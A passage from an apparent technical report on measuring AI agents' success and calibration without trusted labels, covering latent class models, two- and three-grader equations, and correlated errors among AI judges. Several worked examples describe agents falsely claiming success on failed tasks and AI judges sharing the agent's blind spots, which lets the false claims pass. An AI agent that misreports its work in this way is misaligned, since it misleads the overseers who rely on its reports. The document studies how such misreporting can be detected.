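Agreement between graders is not a substitute for trusted labels, because graders can agree when they are all right or when they all make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement on a panel of judges, is zero in both cases. Two copies of a grader that is right 60% of the time agree on every task, whereas two graders that are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on only 82%.

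Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, but it doesn't solve the problem. Walter and Irwig note that kappa tends to be lower when a condition is very common or very rare, even if the observers' error rates stay the same. Suppose two graders err independently, each with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Their kappa is 0.64 if the agent succeeds on half of its tasks and 0.25 if it succeeds on 5%. Walter and Irwig add that the observer who disagrees most often with the majority isn't necessarily the least accurate, and may only be using different criteria.

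Reliability statistics from educational testing have a similar weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short answers for which the correct verdicts were known and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them against ten-item checklists. The KR-20 coefficient, which is higher when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Yet the judge had marked 10.4% of the missing items as present. In simulations that kept the judge's overall error rate at 4.7%, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient therefore depends mainly on the answers and reveals little about the judge.

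### Counting the unknowns

To measure accuracy from verdicts alone, we have to solve for both the success rate and the graders' error rates. Walter and Irwig check whether this is possible by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent values in the data. Each grader adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, and the success rate adds one, so R graders give 2R + 1 unknowns. The data are the shares of tasks with each pattern of verdicts. R graders can produce 2^R patterns, but the shares add up to 1, so only 2^R − 1 of them are independent.

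| Graders | Groups of tasks | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

With two graders, a second group of tasks adds one unknown (its own success rate) and three observable quantities, assuming each grader has the same error rates in both groups. Extra groups don't help with a single grader, because each adds one unknown and only one observable quantity, so there are always two more unknowns than observable quantities.

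If there are fewer observable quantities than unknowns, infinitely many solutions normally fit the data. Even with enough observable quantities, there may be no unique solution, because some of the equations may repeat others. For example, x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20 are two equations with two unknowns, but they don't determine x. Louzada, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Without a Gold Standard*, call having enough observable quantities only the "basic identifiability condition". With two graders and two groups, the equations repeat if the agent succeeds equally often in both groups. The second group then adds data but no new equations, so the evaluator is back to five unknowns and three observable quantities.

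Even when the equations don't repeat each other, they have a second solution that swaps success and failure. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 41% of an agent's work if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, but so does a grader with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1 if the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Adding graders doesn't rule out the second solution, because we can swap success and failure for all of them at once.

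The evaluator has to rule out the mirror image with an assumption, usually that one particular grader has a positive Youden index (J). That assumption is normally safe, but Fiedler's judge of biology answers had a J of 0.09, with an interval that extended below zero. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* instead chooses the solution that agrees better with the judges' majority vote. That choice is wrong if the majority is wrong more often than right.

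### One grader

Hanada and Futami prove that a single grader generally can't determine an agent's calibration, even if its errors are claim-independent. In their example, the stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the grader's pass rate rises steadily from 35% at a stated probability of 0 to 65% at a stated probability of 1. The first two rows of the table show their two explanations of these data, and the other three follow from the same formula.

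| Sensitivity | Specificity | True success rate at stated probability z | True ECE | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 + 0.5z | 1/8 (0.125) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.3125 + 0.375z | 5/32 (0.156) | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | z | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.46z | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.54 + 0.46z | 0.27 | −0.27 |

The scenarios in all five rows produce identical claims and grades, so the agent could be perfectly calibrated, overconfident by 27 points or underconfident by 27 points.

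The data do limit how inaccurate the grader can be. If errors are claim-independent, the pass rate at every level of confidence lies between 1 − t and s, so this grader's sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 0.65. The limits are tighter when pass rates vary more with confidence. If the grader passed nothing at one level and everything at another, it would have to be perfect, and its grades would give the agent's true calibration. But pass rates rarely vary that much with an agent's confidence.

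### Two graders and two groups of tasks

A second grader isn't enough by itself. In another example from Hanada and Futami, an agent succeeds on half of its tasks, and two graders each pass half of them and agree on 62%. The first grader could be right 65% of the time and the second 90%, or the other way round, or each could be right about 74% of the time.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem for medicine by giving the same two tests to two groups of people. They assumed that the disease is more common in one group than the other, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests err independently among people with the same true condition. They thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

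They tried the method on two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a sanatorium study. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This supports the estimates of sensitivity but doesn't check the estimates of specificity. The close match is surprising because two skin tests are much more alike than an X-ray and a blood test.

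To apply this method to calibration, Hanada and Futami use high-confidence and low-confidence predictions as the two groups. An invented example shows how it works for an agent:

| | High-confidence tasks | Low-confidence tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Grader A passes | 76% | 48% |
| Grader B passes | 60% | 40% |
| Both pass | 51.2% | 27.6% |

Grader A's pass rate is 28 points higher on the high-confidence tasks, and grader B's is 20 points higher. Each difference equals the grader's Youden index times the difference in the agent's success rate. The difference in success rate is the same for both graders, so B's Youden index is about 0.71 (20/28) times A's.

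Next, we calculate the covariance of the two graders' verdicts, which is the share of tasks both pass minus the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Both graders pass 51.2% of the high-confidence tasks, compared with an expected 0.76 × 0.60 = 45.6%, so the covariance is 0.056. On the low-confidence tasks, it is 0.276 − 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.084. If the graders err independently, their verdicts are correlated only because both depend on whether the agent succeeded. In a group with success rate μ, the covariance is then J_A × J_B × μ × (1 − μ).

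Dividing each covariance by 0.71 replaces J_B with J_A, which leaves J_A² × μ × (1 − μ). We can also write this using only grader A's pass rate and error rates:

(pass rate − (1 − t)) × (s − pass rate)

This gives two equations for A's two error rates:

- (0.76 − (1 − t)) × (s − 0.76) = 0.0784
- (0.48 − (1 − t)) × (s − 0.48) = 0.1176

The solution is s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, which makes A's Youden index 0.7. The agent's success rate is therefore (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80% on the high-confidence tasks and (0.48 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 40% on the low-confidence ones. The agent was overconfident by 10 points on the first group and 20 points on the second. Grader B's uncorrected grades would have given 30 and 20 points, wrongly placing the larger error in the high-confidence group.

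The agent doesn't have to be well calibrated for this to work. However, using confidence to form the groups has two important consequences.

The first assumption is that the graders' errors don't depend on how confident the agent claims to be. If a judge is more lenient towards confident work, its specificity is lower on the high-confidence tasks, and the solution will usually be wrong. This may go undetected, because six unknowns can normally fit six observable quantities exactly. Dividing the tasks into more levels of confidence makes a check possible. Five levels would give 15 observable quantities for nine unknowns, and a poor fit would show that some assumption is false.

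Louzada and colleagues point out that it is hard to find groups in which tests are equally accurate. They analysed four tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, in Brazilian blood donors. Their model allows error rates to differ between groups, which requires at least three tests. It estimated that two of the tests had a specificity of 97% among donors whose earlier results had been clear, but only 79% among donors with borderline results.

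The other consequence is that the method fails when the agent's confidence is unrelated to success. The success rate is then the same in both groups, and the comparison of the two graders becomes zero divided by zero. The estimates are also unreliable when the success rates are close. In simulations by Louzada and colleagues, standard errors grew as the difference between the groups shrank.

Many agents are close to this point. Consider an agent that succeeds half the time and has an AUROC of 0.58, as Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex when it reviewed finished patches. If its confidence follows one bell curve among successes and another among failures, it will succeed on about 56% of the tasks in the more confident half and 44% in the other. A grader with a Youden index of 0.7 would pass tasks in the more confident half only 8 percentage points more often. With 100 tasks, the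 standard error of that difference is 10 points, so the evaluator often couldn't tell which half had the higher success rate.

The agents that are worst at telling their successes from their failures are therefore the hardest to measure this way. An agent that overstates every probability by 30 points is much easier to measure if it is more confident on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An evaluator could instead divide the tasks into easy and hard groups, whose success rates would differ more, but graders may also make more mistakes on the hard tasks.

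### Three verdicts on the same task

With three graders, the evaluator doesn't need to divide the tasks into groups. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, after studying five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. It is a latent class model, a statistical model that infers a category nobody observed, here the correct rating, from several imperfect verdicts. Each grader has its own error rates, and the graders err independently once the truth is fixed. For three graders who pass or fail an agent's work, the chance that all three pass a task is:

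θ × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − θ) × (1 − t₁) × (1 − t₂) × (1 − t₃)

Seven other formulas like this one cover the other patterns of verdicts. A computer usually finds the solution with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with a rough guess about which tasks succeeded, often the majority vote, and calculates each grader's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to calculate a new probability of success for every task, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Because the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best, Hanada and Futami ran it from ten starting points in several of their experiments.

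Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. At least two of the radiologists reported thickening of the lung lining in 4.5% of the men. If this majority opinion is treated as the truth, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The majority opinion makes the radiologists look better because it counts a man as healthy if two of them missed his condition. But the model's estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points on the miss rates, and nobody knew which men really had the condition.

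For three pass-or-fail verdicts, we can also solve the equations by hand. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the solution from the associations between pairs of tests and among all three. Ameur and colleagues use the same relationships for AI judges of agents:

c_jk = v × J_j × J_k

T = v × (1 − 2θ) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

Here c_jk is the covariance between the verdicts of graders j and k, and v is θ × (1 − θ). To calculate T, we take each grader's verdict on a task (1 or 0), subtract that grader's pass rate, multiply the three results, and average over all tasks.

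Both formulas come from splitting the difference between a verdict and the grader's pass rate into two parts. One part is J × (Y − θ), which depends on whether the agent succeeded, and the other is the grader's error. If the graders err independently, the terms containing errors average to zero when we multiply the graders' differences together. For two graders, the average product is J_j × J_k times the average of (Y − θ)², which is v. For three, it is the product of all three Youden indices times the average of (Y − θ)³, which is v × (1 − 2θ).

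### Using the agent's claim as the third verdict

An evaluator with only two graders can use the agent's claim as the third verdict, because a claim is also an imperfect test of success. Suppose graders A and B mark 10,000 tasks. The evaluator sees only the total column:

| A | B | Agent claims success? | Total tasks | True successes (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | yes | 4,669 | 4,617 |
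| pass | pass | no | 271 | 243 |
| pass | fail | yes | 981 | 513 |
| pass | fail | no | 279 | 27 |
| fail | pass | yes | 721 | 513 |
| fail | pass | no | 139 | 27 |
| fail | fail | yes | 1,929 | 57 |
| fail | fail | no | 1,011 | 3 |

Grader A passed 62% of the tasks, grader B passed 58%, and the agent claimed success on 83%. A and B passed 4,940 tasks in common (49.4%), so their covariance is 0.494 − 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.1344. The same calculation gives 0.0504 for A and the agent's claim, and 0.0576 for B and the claim.

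To find T, we take the share of tasks with three positive verdicts, subtract each verdict's pass rate multiplied by the covariance of the other two, and then subtract the product of the three pass rates:

T = 0.4669 − 0.62 × 0.0576 − 0.58 × 0.0504 − 0.83 × 0.1344 − 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.83 = −0.00806

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels all the Youden indices:

T² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = 1/v − 4

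The left-hand side is 0.167, so v = 1 / 4.167 = 0.24. Since v is θ × (1 − θ), the success rate θ is either 0.4 or 0.6. If all three verdicts have positive Youden indices, a negative T means 1 − 2θ is negative, so θ is 0.6.

The Youden indices follow from the covariances. For grader A:

J_A² = (0.1344 × 0.0504) / (0.0576 × 0.24) = 0.49

This makes A's index 0.7. Grader B's is 0.1344 / (0.24 × 0.7) = 0.8, and the claim's is 0.0504 / (0.24 × 0.7) = 0.3.

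The pass rates then give the individual error rates. The agent claimed success on 83% of tasks, so it claimed success on 0.83 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 65% of the tasks it failed and 65% + 30% = 95% of the tasks it completed. It overstated its success rate by 23 percentage points, and 31% of its claims were false. A majority vote of the three verdicts would have put the success rate at 66%, because it counts a failed task as a success whenever the agent claims success and one grader wrongly passes the task.

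If the agent states probabilities, the evaluator can use a cut-off to turn them into yes-or-no claims and solve for the graders' error rates. The evaluator can then use those rates to correct the grades at each stated probability and calculate the noise-corrected ECE described earlier.

Using the claim as a verdict again requires the graders to err independently of the claim, and it also requires the claim to be informative. If the claim's Youden index were zero, its covariance with each grader would be zero, as would T, and the evaluator would have only the two graders' verdicts to work with, which give too few equations.

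A third informative grader avoids this second problem. Hanada and Futami prove that three informative verdicts are enough to determine the error rates of any further verdict, even an uninformative one. An evaluator with three informative graders could therefore detect that an agent's claims carry no information, which isn't possible with only two graders and the claim.

The method also needs many tasks. In the example, the 95% margin of error on the success rate would be about 20 percentage points with 100 tasks and 6 with 1,000. If all the assumptions held, grading about 440 tasks this way would give an estimate as precise as one from 100 trusted labels.

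A fourth verdict gives 15 observable quantities for nine unknowns, so the evaluator can test how well the statistical model fits. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use extra AI labels this way to test whether errors are independent. They also relax the independence assumption by allowing several AI models to make errors on the same texts, as long as measured features of the texts, such as length or difficulty, account for the shared errors.

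### Tests of the methods

Hanada and Futami tested these methods on simulated data, on real datasets with simulated annotators, and on photographs that people had labelled. They used the true or reference labels only to check the results, except on the tabular datasets, where they also used them to train the original classifiers.

One simulation tested the two-group method with two annotators and 12,000 examples. It used a third of the examples to estimate the annotators' error rates, a third to recalibrate the predictor and a third to test it. Platt scaling lowered the predictor's true ECE from 0.114 to 0.093 when fitted to the annotators' uncorrected labels, and to 0.010 when fitted to the corrected labels. Fitting to the true outcomes would have lowered it to 0.006.

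This was a favourable case because the predictor's confidence was very informative. We can calculate from the simulation that the predictor's AUROC was about 0.92, and that 84% of examples in the high-confidence group were positive, compared with 16% in the other group. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64.

Another simulation used three annotators and two miscalibrated predictors with true ECEs of 0.090 and 0.083. With 8,000 examples, the noise-corrected estimates were off by about 0.004 on average. When the researchers estimated the error rates from half the examples and the ECE from the other half, the average error rose to between 0.006 and 0.008. An evaluator with few tasks can therefore use them all for both steps. Hanada and Futami prove that this is sound if the evaluator chooses the bins in advance.

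On the four tabular datasets described earlier, the simulated annotators' error rates ranged from 2% to 30%. Estimates of those rates based on the annotators' labels and the predictor's confidence were typically off by 1.7 percentage points with two annotators and 1.2 with four. Estimates from the simpler two-group method were typically off by 2.6 points.

The classifiers' true ECE, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.080 before recalibration. It changed as follows with each method:

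| Recalibration method | True ECE after fitting to raw labels | True ECE after fitting to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| Platt scaling | 0.120 | 0.025 |
| Separate correction for each bin | 0.101 | 0.014 |

In all of these tests, the simulated annotators met the method's assumptions by design. The photographs of animals and vehicles, from the CIFAR-10N dataset, were a harder test. Three people had labelled each picture, and an earlier study had found that the labelling errors depended on what the picture looked like. The claim was an AI model's probability that a picture showed an animal. Hanada and Futami used the Dawid-Skene model to estimate the annotators' error rates from their answers alone.

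| | ECE against reference labels | ECE against annotators' average answer | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Fitted to annotators' average answer | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

An evaluator who relied on the annotators' average answer would have chosen the worst of the three versions. The noise-corrected ECE ranked them correctly and was within about 0.003 of the reference value for each one.

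This is encouraging, but grading an agent with AI judges may be harder. It is usually clear whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, and people have little reason to make the same labelling mistakes as an AI model. AI judges, however, often share mistakes with one another and with the agent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also notes that latent class models are more vulnerable to wrong assumptions than methods that rely on a random sample of trusted labels. When evaluators can run the random audit described earlier, Ameur and colleagues would use a panel of judges only to check how much the result depends on the assumptions.

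## When do methods without trusted labels give wrong answers?

Methods without trusted labels assume that graders' errors are independent, given whether the agent actually succeeded. If two graders tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than independent graders would. The extra agreement makes a latent class model overestimate the accuracy of both, and usually underestimate the accuracy of a grader that disagrees with them. If one of the two graders is the agent itself, its self-assessment can look much more accurate than it is.

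### Two graders with the same weakness

Suppose an agent completes 600 of 1,000 tasks and three graders check its work. Graders A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Grader C is more accurate, with 0.9 for both. A and B each wrongly pass 80 of the 400 failures. If they erred independently, they would both pass about 16 of the same failures, but suppose they both pass 64, perhaps because neither of them runs the code. All other errors are independent. Solving the three-verdict equations from the previous section now gives wrong answers:

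| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 60% | 68% |
| Specificity of A and B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Youden index of A and B | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity of C | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Youden index of C | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The model splits the tasks into two groups so that the three graders' verdicts are unrelated within each group. The true split into successes and failures doesn't meet this condition, because A's and B's verdicts are related among the failures. The split that does meet it groups the successes with about 79 failures that A and B pass as often as they pass successes. C correctly fails about 71 of those 79, but the model counts these verdicts as mistakes, so it rates C as the worst of the three graders when C is actually the best.

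The problem can't be detected from the data. With three graders, there are seven unknowns and seven observable quantities, and these estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every pattern of verdicts. Grading more tasks would only narrow the confidence interval around 68%.

A model that allows for dependence between errors can still give wrong answers, because errors can be related in many ways. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the data almost equally well but give different error rates for the tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 patients in Thailand. Four of the tests detect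 antibodies, so their errors are probably related. Three models that allowed for this in different ways predicted the data almost equally well, but their estimates of the sensitivity of the fifth test, a laboratory culture, were 60%, 67% and 74%.

### An agent and a judge with the same blind spots

The same thing can happen when the agent's claim is one of the three verdicts. In the example with 10,000 tasks from the previous section, the agent succeeded on 6,000 and wrongly claimed success on 2,600 of the 4,000 failures. Grader A wrongly passed 800 failures. When their errors were independent, the agent had claimed success on 520 of those 800. Now suppose grader A is an AI judge similar to the agent and tends to miss the same bugs, so the number is 720 instead. The judge then passes 28% of the failures that the agent claimed as successes and 6% of the failures the agent admitted. Grader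 B still errs independently of both.

| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 60% | 68% |
| Share claimed minus success rate | +23 points | +15 points |
| False-claim rate | 31% | 23% |
| Youden index of the claims | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Youden index of judge A | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Youden index of grader B | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The model counts about 770 successes that the agent did not achieve. It also overestimates how often grader B, the only grader that could have exposed the false claims, rejects good work.

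Here, the uncorrected grades gave better estimates of the gap than the model did. Judge A passed 62% of the tasks and grader B passed 58%, which gives gaps of 21 and 25 points. The true gap was 23 points, and the model estimated 15.

A very strong overlap can produce an impossible estimate. If all 800 of the judge's wrong passes were on tasks the agent had claimed, the equations would give judge A a specificity of 103%. Software that keeps every rate between 0 and 1 would hide this warning sign. A weaker overlap doesn't push any estimate outside that range, so there is no warning sign to see.

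The agent and the judge might instead make the same mistakes on successful tasks, both marking good work as failed. The model would then underestimate the success rate and overestimate the gap, but it would still make the agent's claims look more informative than they are. This seems less likely to matter for agents like the one in the example, which reported failure on only 5% of its successful tasks.

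### How badly the model failed when researchers knew the truth

Some medical studies have used a latent class model on data that also had a trusted reference. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses an example from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. In that example, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a gold standard showed who had a hearing impairment.

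| | Sensitivity, gold standard | Sensitivity, model | Specificity, gold standard | Specificity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 66% | 84% | 60% | 87% |
| Test 2 | 63% | 76% | 64% | 87% |
| Test 3 | 75% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

The model overestimated the Youden index of every test, by more than a factor of two. It also estimated that 54% of the people were impaired, compared with 42% according to the gold standard.

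Here all three tests looked more accurate than they were, whereas one grader in the invented examples looked less accurate. Spencer's explanation builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax. The category the model infers may not match the condition that doctors care about. If the test results depend on the true condition only through that category, and each test does at least as well as guessing, then the model's estimated error rate for each test is no higher than the true rate.

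For agents, the category might be "work that looks finished". If all the graders respond to how the work looks, the model will measure how well they recognise finished-looking work and report the result as their accuracy at recognising success. Grader C in the first example was penalised because it responded to whether the work was correct.

Keddie and colleagues simulated data so that they could set the true values. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four tests were similar to one another, with a typical sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.9. The fifth represented a laboratory culture and erred independently of the others, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.99. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each pattern of dependence and fitted five models to each dataset.

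When the four similar tests tended to miss the same infected people, the model that assumed independence underestimated the specificity of the culture. Its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time, compared with 97% for a model that allowed for the dependence. The likely reason is the same as for grader C. If all four similar tests miss an infected person, the model tends to classify that person as healthy, so a correct positive culture counts as a false positive.

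Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard, even when the independence assumption is false. Treating the culture as perfect underestimated the specificity of the other four tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the intervals never contained the true specificity, whether or not the tests' errors were related.

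This is consistent with the agent example, where the uncorrected grades gave a better estimate of the gap than the model did. That happened because each grader's wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled, which an evaluator without trusted labels can't count on. Together, the two results mean that a latent class model may give better or worse estimates than raw grades, depending on which errors the graders share.

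### Can a fourth grader reveal shared errors?

A fourth verdict lets the evaluator test how well the model fits, and the covariances between verdicts show how this works. If the graders err independently, each covariance is v × J_j × J_k, as before. If we split the four graders into two pairs and multiply the pairs' covariances, we should therefore get the same number for every split:

c_AB × c_CD = c_AC × c_BD = c_AD × c_BC

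Suppose we add a grader D to the first example, as accurate as C and independent of the others. The covariance is 0.166 for A and B, 0.154 for C and D, and 0.134 for every other pair. Multiplying the covariances of A and B and of C and D gives 0.025, while the other two ways of splitting the graders into pairs each give 0.018. With enough tasks, an evaluator would notice the mismatch.

The mismatch doesn't show which graders share errors. The product for the split that pairs A with B and C with D is too large, but shared errors in either pair could cause that. An evaluator who guessed wrong would add a dependence between C and D, the two best graders, and keep trusting A and B.

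In simulations by medical statisticians, a common diagnostic plot tended to flag the wrong pair of tests as making related errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, of which tests 1 and 2 made related errors among people with the disease. The simulations covered 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence, with 1,000 datasets for each. The researchers then fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent, and used the plot to look for pairs of tests whose agreement the model failed to explain. The plot flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12% of datasets, and tests 3 and 4, whose errors were unrelated, in 65%.

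One of their examples shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so every pair would agree on 82% of people if errors were independent. Tests 1 and 2 made related errors, which raised their agreement to 87%. Fitting the model changed the estimates of the tests' accuracy and the disease's prevalence until the predicted agreement for that pair was 86%. With those estimates, the predicted agreement between tests 3 and 4 was only 79%, compared with an actual 82%. As a result, tests 3 and 4 appeared to have related errors, while tests 1 and 2 did not.

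The plot worked as intended when tests 3 and 4 were clearly more accurate than tests 1 and 2. The two more accurate tests then agreed with each other most, so the model fitted them instead and correctly flagged the other two as the problem. Two accurate graders with unrelated errors are therefore more useful to an evaluator than a larger number of similar ones.

These checks can also miss the problem. Across all the datasets, the tools detected that something was wrong in 65% to 74% of cases, and in 42% to 59% when the dataset had only 500 people. The model typically overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by up to 40. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) found the same weakness in simulations based on three real studies. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic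 research, tests of fit often failed to detect dependence strong enough to matter. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so evaluators should expect the same difficulty.

More data won't help if every grader responds to the same misleading feature. If all four graders pass work that looks finished, and their remaining errors are unrelated, a model with two groups fits the data perfectly, but it separates work that looks finished from work that doesn't, rather than correct work from incorrect work.

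### How strongly AI judges' errors are related

A 2026 study of panels of AI judges suggests that the dependence is strong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges with reference labels on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of verdicts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

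By this formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. These shared errors are the most harmful kind for methods that rely on agreement. A latent class model, for example, would assign the wrong answer a probability close to 1 because all nine verdicts match.

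Judges of agents' work also make correlated errors. The AgentRewardBench analysis that Ameur and colleagues quote compared three judges' verdicts on runs of similar length with the same true outcome. The dependence between judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, where zero means independent errors. Two of the judges used the same underlying model.

Length did not account for all of these shared errors, so adjusting for it, as Egami and Shin's method allows, would not be enough. Adjusting for more features of each run might work better, but an evaluator would have to know which ones to measure. Egami and Shin also recommend using models from different families and choosing prompts at random for each model, which could reduce the shared errors before any correction.

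Dependence between judges can also lead to wrong verdicts on individual tasks, even when the evaluator knows each judge's exact accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges of known accuracy, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence counts the agreement of those two as two separate pieces of evidence, so it chooses the opposite label from a method that accounts for the dependence.

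### Asking one judge many times

Getting three or more verdicts by asking a single AI judge the same question repeatedly can distort a latent class model's estimates, because a judge that confidently repeats a mistake looks like several graders agreeing. Repeated votes also did little to improve a judge's accuracy, as described in the earlier section on claim-independent errors.

Zhang and Martinez tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 items where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore gave only as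 much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and by the formula above, more repeats could not have raised this above two.

They then fitted a latent class model that treated the ten verdicts as independent. Two sets of items, seven models and three prompts gave 42 tests, and the latent class model underestimated the judge's total error rate in all of them, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers the judge accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. Most items had received ten passes or ten fails, and if verdicts are assumed to be independent, this consistency implies that the judge rarely makes mistakes.

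People's repeated answers can be misleading in the same way. Spencer describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades. According to the model, the first question missed 2% of the graduates who had received a D or an F, and the third missed 1%. According to the university's records, the figures were 26% and 25%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not admit it, will probably give the same answer however the question is worded. Asking an agent three differently worded questions about its own success would carry the same risk.

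Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model that allows repeated verdicts on the same item to be correlated. Each item has its own probability of a pass, which varies around the judge's average for successes or failures, and a single extra parameter describes the strength of the correlation. The model generally needs at least five verdicts per item, compared with three when errors are independent.

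On the balanced set of items, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong passes contained the true value 90% of the time. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, about twelve times as wide as the independence model's. Their coverage was high mainly because they were wide enough to reflect how little information ten correlated verdicts provide.

The correction also works less well when the correlation is high, which is when an evaluator needs it most. In a simulation with ten verdicts per item, the judge's two error rates added up to 25%. At a correlation of 0.75, the independence model underestimated this total by 17 percentage points and the new model by 10. At 0.90, they underestimated it by 22 and 19 points, respectively. With the standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7.

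The beta-binomial model also estimated the success rate less accurately when the judge was less accurate. Its estimate was off by about 3 points on average when the judge's Youden index was above 0.8, and by 34 points when the index was below 0.2. In the cases where the judge was better than guessing, revealing the true labels for a tenth of the items cut the average error from 12 points to 3. Zhang and Martinez chose those items to have a representative mix of correct and incorrect answers, so a random sample would have helped somewhat less.

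### Adding dependence or prior knowledge to the model

When evaluators know which graders are likely to share errors, they can include that dependence in the model. Keddie and colleagues found in simulations that allowing similar tests to share errors among infected people reduced precision by no more than 2% when the errors were in fact independent. They recommend including a term for this dependence even if researchers are unsure whether it exists.

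In a model that allowed for shared errors among both infected and uninfected people, the estimates for the culture test were less precise, and between 3% and 13% of the fits failed standard checks that the calculation had settled on an answer. An evaluator using such a model would also need more than three graders to estimate the extra terms, because the independence model already has as many unknowns as three graders' data can determine.

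Working out from the data which graders depend on each other is much harder. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated tests with dependence patterns taken mostly from real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. Models that included the correct dependence terms did substantially better than the independence model, though their performance varied. The researchers then tried including a term for every pair of tests, with a prior that pulled small terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when errors were related only among people with the disease, but with more complex patterns the calculations often failed to converge.

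The source of dependence between AI judges is sometimes known in advance, for example when two judges use the same base model. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) uses a method that gives less weight to agents whose answers are correlated. This weighting helps only with the dependence that the method detects, and judges from different companies can also share mistakes.

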